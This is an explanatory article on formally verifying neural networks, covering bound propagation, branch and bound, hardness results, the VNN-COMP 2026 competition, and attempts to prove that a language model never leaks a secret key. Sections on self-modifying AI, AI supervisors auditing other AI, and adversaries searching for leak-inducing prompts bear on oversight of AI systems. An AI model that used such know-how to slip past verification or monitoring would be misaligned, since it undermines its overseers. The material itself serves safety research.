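Other properties turned out to be false. In one case, the verifier found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice, and the designers planned to retrain that network. In another, 35 networks broke a rule about distant, slower aircraft, but the researchers later decided the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the rule hadn't allowed for. So a counterexample can also reveal a mistake in the specification.

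### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property to prove is z ≤ 2.5.

One approach is bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute limits on the network's values that hold for every allowed input. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and z lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, IBP can't prove the property.

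The property may still be true, because IBP ignores that both sums depend on the same inputs. The first ReLU reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1, so no input makes both reach 2.

Such errors can grow quickly from layer to layer. To spread a network over two processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use IBP for some intermediate limits instead of a more precise method. In a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits, this moved the final limits by up to about 6. In a six-layer network, it moved them by nearly 800, which left them correct but far too loose to be useful.

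The more precise method was CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. CROWN replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If a neuron's input u lies between a negative number a and a positive number b, then

ReLU(u) ≤ b(u − a)/(b − a)

The right-hand side is the line that meets ReLU at both ends of the range. In the example, a = −2 and b = 2, so ReLU(u) ≤ u/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives

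z ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This is better than 4 because x₂ cancels out, but it still isn't enough. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing one layer of ReLUs at a time, until it has a linear formula in the inputs alone, whose largest value is easy to find.

CROWN also needs a line below each ReLU. Any line αu with α between 0 and 1 works, because ReLU(u) ≥ αu. Xu and colleagues' method, alpha-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically to get the tightest bound. In the example, using the same α for both neurons gives z ≥ 2αx₁ ≥ −2α. With α = 1, the lower bound is only −2, but α = 0 gives the correct minimum, 0.

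Changing α doesn't improve the upper limit of 3 in this small network, but it can improve the limits in deeper networks, because better limits on early neurons allow tighter lines for later ones. A poor choice of α still gives a true result, but a less precise one.

### Splitting the problem into cases

To prove z ≤ 2.5, a verifier can use branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases until it proves every case or finds a counterexample. The natural places to split are the unstable neurons, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines as those whose input can be either positive or negative. Once a case fixes the sign of a neuron's input, the ReLU is zero if that sign is negative and equal to the input if it is positive, so the verifier no longer needs to approximate it.

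1. If x₁ + x₂ < 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 2, so z ≤ 2. This case is finished.
2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂. Using the line for the second gives z ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, which isn't enough, so this case needs another split.
3. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0, then z = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
4. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then z = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The finished cases cover every input, so z never exceeds 2 and the property is true. If the property had been z ≤ 1.5, the search could have ended with a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where z = 2.

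IBP, CROWN and alpha-CROWN are incomplete methods, which can prove a property but return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. A complete method always reaches a yes or no if it has enough time. Both kinds can be sound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods were special cases of branch and bound.

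A method can split every unstable neuron and still be incomplete. Suppose the example had a third neuron, ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5). The first two sums can both be positive only if x₁ is positive, and the third is positive only if x₁ is below −0.5. No input makes all three positive, so that case is empty and there is nothing to check. But ordinary bound propagation drops the conditions that define a case, so it may fail to prove the empty case and have no neurons left to split. Xu and colleagues solved this by calling a slower program, when necessary, to check whether a case contains any inputs.

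Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the conditions in bound propagation itself. In the last case above, z = 2x₁. A method that forgets the conditions knows only that x₁ ≥ −1, so it concludes that z ≥ −2. But both sums are at least 0 in this case, so subtracting multiples of them can only make the result smaller. For any β₁ and β₂ that aren't negative,

z ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

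With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0, so z ≥ 0. Beta-CROWN searches for good values of β as well as α. It can process many cases in parallel on graphics chips, and on a common benchmark it was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with traditional solvers.

A finished list of cases could serve as a certificate, since a small program would only have to confirm that the cases cover all of X and that the arithmetic in each is right. Without such a check, people have to trust the verifier, which is often a large program that rounds its numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in their verifier but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness. They suggested producing proofs that a separate program could check.

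### Why the number of cases explodes

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and no computer could check 2³⁰⁰ cases. But fixing a few neurons often fixes many others, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons fixed all the rest. Even so, proving one property for 41 of these tiny networks took 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours.

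A cleverer method might avoid many of these cases, but probably not always. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network:

1. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and n clauses such as "A or not B or C". The goal is to make every clause true at once.
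2. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not B" becomes 1 − B.
3. Each clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are its three parts. This equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is.
4. The network adds up the clauses. The property to verify is that the total never reaches n.

A counterexample to this property is a solution to the puzzle. Extra neurons force inputs between 0 and 1 close to one end or the other. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

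*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs some flaws in the original proof and shows that the problem is this hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves the same for networks with at most four neurons in each layer.

A research assistant can show that a property is false by giving one input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the network once. But finding such an input is an NP-complete problem, so a true property may have no comparably short proof. Most complexity theorists expect that some true properties have only extremely long proofs, in which case even a perfect assistant couldn't always provide a proof that is practical to check.

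### Networks that run in a loop

A language model M writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The claim that M never reveals a secret key K therefore covers many passes through the network. Bournez and colleagues studied how this repetition affects the difficulty of verification, using small ReLU networks that receive their own output as input. They showed that these networks can imitate any computer program by storing its entire memory in the digits of a few numbers.

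In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a related question about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They considered encoders, which read a text and accept or reject it, and asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one text.

| System | Restriction | Difficulty of finding out whether a bad input exists |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | One pass | NP-complete |
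| ReLU network in a loop | Number of steps no larger than the length of the problem's description | NP-complete |
| ReLU network in a loop | Number of steps up to a huge limit, such as 10¹⁰⁰ | NEXPTIME-complete |
| ReLU network in a loop | None | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Texts of any length, with precision that may grow with the text | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Numbers of fixed precision | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

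"NEXPTIME" means that even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially long. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

The undecidable cases don't exactly describe real computers, which have finitely many states and store each number with a fixed number of digits. But *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that for some specifications, networks with rounded numbers are probably harder to verify than idealised ones. A proof about the idealised network may also not hold for the rounded one that people run.

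### No verifier for every system

Some researchers argue that verifying the safety of advanced AI is impossible in principle. They often rely on Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the idea with a program built to defeat the verifier. Applied to the secret key, their argument is as follows:

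1. Suppose a verifier V can always tell whether a program will reveal K.
2. Somebody writes a program D that contains a copy of V and runs it on D's own code.
3. If V's answer is "safe", D prints K. If the answer is "unsafe", D prints a harmless message.
4. V is wrong either way, so no such verifier exists.

The argument rules out a verifier that gives a correct answer about every program. It doesn't rule out one that sometimes answers "unknown", as incomplete methods do, or proofs about particular programs, such as Claude's proofs about the 239 fuzz tests. D is designed to defeat V, but engineers can design systems to be easy to verify.

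Melo and colleagues mainly recommend starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This can produce infinitely many systems that provably have the property. They also point out that an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation. If its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, so whether the network has the property is decidable, though testing every input usually takes far too much computation.

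Melo and colleagues' less demanding solution is an output filter, like the one for K, that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. They admit that the main difficulty is defining "unacceptable". They also warn in an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), that putting a model in an agent's loop can destroy the guarantee, because the loop may never finish. A counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps restores decidability.

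### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) presents a newer argument about individual outputs. It combines an AI's input, its output and a safety policy into one string x. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written C(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity.

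Hasan proves that a sound formal system cannot prove "P(x) and C(x) > n" for any x once n is large enough. If such a proof existed, a program could search through all proofs until it found one of this form, then print the x in it. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, and writing down n = 1,000,000 takes 20 bits. For large n, the program would be shorter than n bits. But C(x) > n means that no program that short prints x, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

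The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify every safe output above a certain complexity. It rules out proving both that x obeys the policy and that x is complex. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that x's complexity is unprovable by itself, and a safety argument doesn't need to prove it. If the policy is that the output must not contain K, a simple program can check any output, however random it looks, and the record of that check is a proof of P(x).

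The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on this conclusion. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, much as Necula and Lee proposed for untrusted programs.

### Systems that change themselves

The strongest case for impossibility is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which directly answers Melo and colleagues. He accepts that people can, in principle, verify one fixed, finite system, though this may take an impractical amount of computing. But he argues that an advanced AI may rewrite itself, so a guarantee would have to cover whatever it becomes. He proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that lasting guarantees are possible only for systems that have stopped changing, which he calls "narrow".

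By that definition, a language model whose weights no longer change could count as narrow, however many subjects it can discuss. People could also require a system that does change to prove each new version safe before running it, so nobody would have to predict every possible change. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code as a sacrifice because it restricts how the system can develop. This is a real drawback, since the system would have to reject safe changes that it couldn't prove safe, but no unsafe change would get through if the checker and specification were right.

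He also argues that using another AI as a supervisor only moves the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs auditing. This is a serious objection to a supervisor that has to judge the system unaided, but a much weaker one to a proof checker, which doesn't need to understand the system.

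## How large a network can be verified, and for which properties?

The largest network in the 2026 round of the field's main competition has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Verifiers proved that limited changes to a few photographs don't alter the labels the network gives them. Researchers have so far obtained much weaker guarantees for language models.

### The 2026 competition

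The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds, that it fails (with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented computers of equal cost. They group the problems into benchmarks and scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

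Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines alpha-CROWN and Beta-CROWN with branch and bound, won the 2026 competition with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points on the main track. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list it as the winner from 2021 to 2024, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records another win in 2025. Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, created it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

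Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, or 94%. It also solved all 245 problems on a second track. The table shows its results on eight of the 24 main-track benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
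| ViT | Classifies small pictures with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Recognises road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies small pictures | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| cGAN | Generates pictures of a car at a given distance | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

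The 94% overstates how well verifiers would do on the networks people actually use. Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. The entrants vote on which benchmarks count in the main track, and the winning team proposed seven of those benchmarks, although it removed the easiest problems from several. Proposers also simplify networks so that the tools might be able to verify them, and the transformers in the ViT benchmark, for example, have only two or three layers.

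A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter network, but only 123 of 200 properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, most of whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

Verification has become much faster on ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

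### Which properties

Many of the problems concern local robustness, which is a small part of safety. Others concern properties more closely tied to the network's purpose. For example, a network that estimates the size of a database query's result must give a larger estimate for a larger query. One that predicts how long an aircraft part will last must keep its prediction within a stated range when the sensor readings are within their own stated ranges. One that proposes settings for a power grid must not exceed the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance.

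One benchmark resembles a small version of Guaranteed Safe AI, with a controller for a small drone, a model of how the drone moves, and a specification of stability. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. But the model of the drone is itself a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of motion, so the value of each proof depends on how accurately the network imitates them.

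Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One benchmark uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove it robust to such changes on 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. This loss of accuracy, noticeable even on small pictures, matters for proposals such as Dalrymple's, which would train AI systems to be verifiable.

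### Where the memory goes

VGGNet16 has more parameters than the 124 million in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. Modern language models are far larger. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

A verifier needs memory for the network and for its own calculations. The usual tools keep everything on one graphics processor, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried spreading the work over two. They tested one method that loosened the limits and another in which each processor stores half of every layer's weights. In the second method, the processors assemble each layer just before using it and discard the full copy afterwards. This method gave exactly the same limits as one processor and cut peak memory by 34–39% for wide networks.

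That memory saving disappeared once the verifier began splitting problems into cases. Alpha-CROWN chooses a slope for each unstable neuron, and the best slopes differ from case to case, so a verifier that processes thousands of cases at once has to store thousands of sets of slopes. In one test, a network for reading handwritten digits had 1.5 megabytes of weights, but the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory, and the extra communication added about 4 megabytes to each.

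Transformers also took far more memory to verify than to store. One with 75,000 parameters has 0.3 megabytes of weights, but verifying it took about a gigabyte for 78 cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among processors. Their experiments used only two processors, so they don't show how well this would work with more. Dividing the slopes would also leave the number of cases unchanged.

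### What language models add

A transformer uses attention, which lets each token draw on other tokens. An attention layer gives each of K tokens a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The attention weights add up to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. This is harder to bound than a ReLU because changing one score changes every weight. Attention also multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed numbers.

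Small changes are harder to define for text than for images, because a word can't vary gradually the way a photograph's brightness can. A language model turns each token into a vector, and a verifier can try to prove a property for every point in a small box around that vector. But the box may contain no other token's vector, so the proof may cover only one real text.

The safeNLP benchmark uses larger boxes, each containing the vectors for several rewordings of one sentence. Its networks detect whether somebody is asking a chatbot if it is human, or asking for medical advice. The proofs don't cover the separate language model that produces the vectors. Many points in a box correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

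*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the idea of small boxes to all 12 layers of GPT-2 to check whether the most likely next token stays the same when the vectors change slightly. With the method's safety multiplier set to 1.5, random sampling found cases that had been wrongly certified. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed them, but at one distance the share of certified cases fell from 54% to 40%. The result is impressive for a model of that size, but it isn't a proof, because the multiplier was chosen on the grounds that sampling stopped finding mistakes.

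Finally, a language model's output becomes part of its next input. Even if a verifier can narrow each new token down to 20 possibilities, after 100 tokens it still has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible answers to consider.

### The secret key and 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ messages

Suppose model M has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and users can send it messages of 1,000 tokens. The number of possible messages is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

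*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that sees only M's inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try every possible message, because any message it skips might be the one that makes M reveal the key K. Even a computer that had tested a billion billion messages every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

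A verifier that looks inside the network can do better, because one calculation covers a whole box of similar photographs. VGGNet16 takes 150,528 numbers per photograph as input, and some of the competition's problems allow all of them to change. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁴⁵³¹³ photographs, far more than there are messages to M.

The secret-key claim concerns every message, not just slight variations of one, so it has no such box. A verifier could draw a box big enough to hold the vectors of all 50,000 tokens at each of the 1,000 positions, but limits that hold over a box that large would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything about K.

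The competition's new property language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a better specification because it can describe two runs of the same network. Secrecy could then mean that, for every message x and any two keys K₁ and K₂ that the database accepts, M gives the user the same answer with either key when it makes the same random choices. A model that writes the key backwards or confirms a correct guess would violate this. The property is much closer to what people mean by keeping a secret, but it is no easier to prove for a large model.

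### Tighter limits for softmax

At every attention layer, a verifier must calculate how small the weighted average can be, given only a range for each score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this part of the problem exactly.

Suppose there are three tokens with values 0, 1 and 4, and each exp(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 2. Moving one score while the others stay fixed always pushes the average in a single direction, so the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its range. That leaves 2³ = 8 combinations. But a low average needs large weights on the small values, so after sorting the values it is enough to try four:

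| exp(s₁), exp(s₂), exp(s₃) | Weighted average of 0, 1 and 4 |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

The minimum is 1.20. For K tokens, the method tries K + 1 combinations instead of 2ᴷ.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small image classifiers with a single attention block. One model distinguished handwritten zeros from ones by reading 16 patches of each picture. For changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel value, CROWN proved robustness for 20.3% of the correctly classified pictures, and the new method did so for 77.8%. With all ten digits, CROWN's share fell to 0.1% and the new method's to 1.2%.

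They also proved that no sound method can get a tighter limit from the score ranges alone. Getting a tighter limit will require information that the ranges leave out, such as that two scores can't both be high for the same input. Language models have many attention blocks in a row, so small errors can grow from one block to the next.

### Turning a transformer into a simpler machine

Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and reads a text one token at a time. It multiplies the weights along each possible path through its states and adds up the results. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing these automata and checking their properties.

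The first step of the translation turns the attention layer into a machine that reads tokens in order. Attention computes a weighted average, so the machine can keep one running total for the numerator and another for the denominator. (The published formula divides by the denominator once too often, but this is easy to fix.) The second step is to tabulate the machine's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, then find a small automaton that approximately reproduces the table.

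So far the construction covers only a one-layer transformer, and the table grows fast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings of at most two tokens, it would already have 2.5 billion rows.

Agarwal and colleagues also offer a statistical test that needs only samples of a model's output. It checks, with a chosen level of confidence, whether the model's distribution of outputs is within distance ε of an automaton's. This could work for a model of any size, but it can miss rare failures. If ε is 0.01, an automaton that never reveals K could count as close to a model that reveals it in 0.5% of its outputs.

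### Probabilities instead of proofs

If M chooses its words at random, it may reveal K in response to a message on one occasion and not reveal it in response to the same message on another. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability p that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

The simplest approach is to sample answers. If none of n answers is harmful, a standard formula gives an upper limit:

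p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,000 harmless answers and 99% confidence, p is at most about 0.53%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 5.3 million harmless answers. Sampling also gives no useful lower limit until a harmful answer turns up.

Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harmful answers directly. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the model itself supplies the probability of each branch. The search works as follows:

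1. Compare the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm.
2. Use that direction to steer the search towards branches that are likely to be harmful.
3. When a partial answer is harmful, stop there, because nothing that follows can undo the harm.
4. Multiply the model's original probabilities along each harmful branch, and add up the results.

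The true value of p can't be lower than this sum, even if the steering works badly, because the sum may leave out some harmful answers but includes only harmful ones. The sum is exact and needs no confidence level, provided that the program that labels answers as harmful is correct. For the secret key, that program could look for K. The method produced useful lower limits for current language models, and the size of the tree doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

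But a lower limit on harm can show that a model is dangerous, not that it is safe. If the search finds answers containing K with a total probability of 0.0003, M reveals K at least that often when it receives that prompt. If the search finds none, p could still have any value. Adding up the probabilities of harmless answers would give an upper limit, but that limit would be low only if the answers found accounted for nearly all of the probability, and long answers can vary in too many ways for that.

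### A limit for typical prompts is not a proof for all prompts

Other researchers estimate how often a model fails by testing it on many prompts drawn from a chosen collection. Suppose M keeps K secret in response to 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a record of ordinary conversations. By the formula above, we can be 99% confident that M reveals K in response to at most 0.53% of prompts drawn in the same way, which still allows about 5,300 leaks per million prompts.

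The statistical limit provides even less assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. If only one prompt in 10¹² makes M print the key, the limit would still hold after somebody found that prompt and posted it online. A proof for all inputs would show that no such prompt exists.

Statistical limits are still useful for estimating how often accidents will happen in ordinary use. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that work on large language models has mostly turned to statistical guarantees or to guarantees about the software around the model. The filter that blocks K is such software, and a proof about it covers every message, however large M is.

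### Are the verifiers themselves right?

A verifier's answer is only as reliable as its method, its code and its arithmetic. The competition's penalty is supposed to discourage mistakes, since one wrong answer cancels 15 right ones. On safeNLP, the verifier NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 that the organisers marked wrong, so its total was

963 × 10 − 86 × 150 = −3,270

"Wrong" doesn't always mean a false proof. The tool Agate received 955 penalties after a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

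False proofs are harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can penalise a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT got full marks for saying that all 200 properties hold, although alpha-beta-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, and no tool found one for the rest, so a program that always answered "holds" would have got the same score. ACT may still have been right every time.

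The competition also rewards correct answers that a tool reaches by unsound means. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation. It got full marks on two benchmarks, although its developer says that its claims to have verified a property are unsound.

Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. One turns logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. Another, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. On its 60 problems, alpha-beta-CROWN gave 59 right answers and one that the organisers penalised. Vibecheck, the AI-written verifier, solved only 53 but made no mistakes, so it scored higher. It received no penalties on the main track.

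A subtler problem is that verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample's input has to obey the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise other tools.

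Published results show that verification tools can contradict each other. On a benchmark of 50 properties about automatic cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each refuted 17. That adds up to 51, so at least one property was both proved and refuted, but none of these tools received a penalty. For a real safety claim, someone would have to find out which answer was right for the network as it actually runs.

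A certificate could settle many of these doubts. Tools already have to supply a counterexample when they refute a property, but they supply no evidence when they prove one. Of alpha-beta-CROWN's 3,164 solutions on the main track, 1,182 came with a counterexample, and readers have to trust the verifier for the other 1,982.

A verifier like alpha-beta-CROWN could produce a certificate by recording its list of cases and the slopes and multipliers it used for each. A small checker could then recompute every limit with exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier would no longer matter. These certificates could be very large, since the slopes alone can fill gigabytes. Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, are working on verifiers that produce proofs, and Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require them. Until then, anyone who relies on a proof from Vibecheck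 is trusting code that an AI wrote.

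## Can understanding a network from the inside make proofs possible?

A person can prove that column addition works for every pair of 64-digit numbers without trying any of them, by showing that each column and its carry are correct. A proof about a neural network could be short for the same reason if we knew what method the network had learned, and mechanistic interpretability might tell us. Bound propagation doesn't use such knowledge, because it handles every network the same way.

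### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single attention layer and no ReLU layers. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so the researchers could also run the models on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

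The claim to prove was that a model's accuracy over all inputs is at least b. Gross and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They studied one model and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4.
2. They wrote programs that calculate b from a model's weights, and proved that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.
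3. They ran the programs on all 151 models. The record of each run completes the proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

In the input 17, 42, 5, 30, for example, 42 is 12 higher than 30, so it gets nearly three million times as much attention, and the model outputs 42.

Because the second step holds for all weights, a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If the explanation doesn't match how the model works, b comes out low. An untrusted AI could therefore supply the explanation, as long as a proof checker confirmed the general argument and the calculation.

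### What a shorter proof costs

The longest proof runs the model on every input. A much shorter one uses a fact about attention to check fewer cases. In the example, 17 and 5 are distractions. If the model gives the right answer when only one of them appears, as in 17, 42, 17, 30 and 5, 42, 5, 30, it also gives the right answer when they appear together. The program therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other at a time. If the model read ten numbers instead of four, running it on every input would take more than 100 billion times as long, while the shorter proof would take about six times as long.

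Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Consider three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Consider two at a time, using the full explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining limits | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
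| Simplify one part of the model, with a crude limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses another 25 points.

The trick in the fourth row shows how knowing the mechanism helps. Suppose one part of a network contributes −y and another contributes y + e, where y is 0 or 10 and e is −1 or 1. A proof that bounds each part separately can only show that the total is at least −11, with −10 from the first part and −1 from the second, although this would require y to be 10 and 0 at once. Somebody who knows that both parts depend on y can cancel it first and get the correct minimum, −1.

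The researchers also found that, with proofs of the same length, they could generally prove a higher accuracy for models that fitted the simple explanation more closely. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to grade explanations of a network. It cites two later studies that use compact proofs.

A lower limit b on average accuracy can be proved even when part of the network is unexplained, since the unexplained part only reduces b. But a proof that model M never reveals the secret key K must cover every conversation. A proof that M keeps K secret in 95.3% of conversations wouldn't rule out leaks in the other 47 per thousand, even if M never leaked K.

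### Small errors that add up

An explanation rarely accounts for everything in a network. Gross and colleagues' models contain small numbers that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the most harm this noise could do. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 100. Unless somebody can prove that they cancel, the proof must allow for a sum of 10,000.

Multiplication makes this worse. The models calculate attention by multiplying several matrices (tables of weights) together. Replacing their product with a simple approximation caused only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately, to avoid the computation needed to multiply them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless.

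Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability tools wouldn't help, because there would be no further structure to find. Their models have only one layer, while a large language model has many in which errors could grow.

### Certifying where a model attends

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* asks for much less than an explanation of the whole network. Researchers often work out what an attention head (one of several attention calculations in a layer) does by looking at single inputs. The paper's method checks whether an observation still holds when the vectors for the input tokens change slightly. It can certify three things about a head:

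- the same token always gets the most attention;
- a chosen group of tokens always gets at least a stated share;
- the attention stays concentrated, or spread out, to within stated limits.

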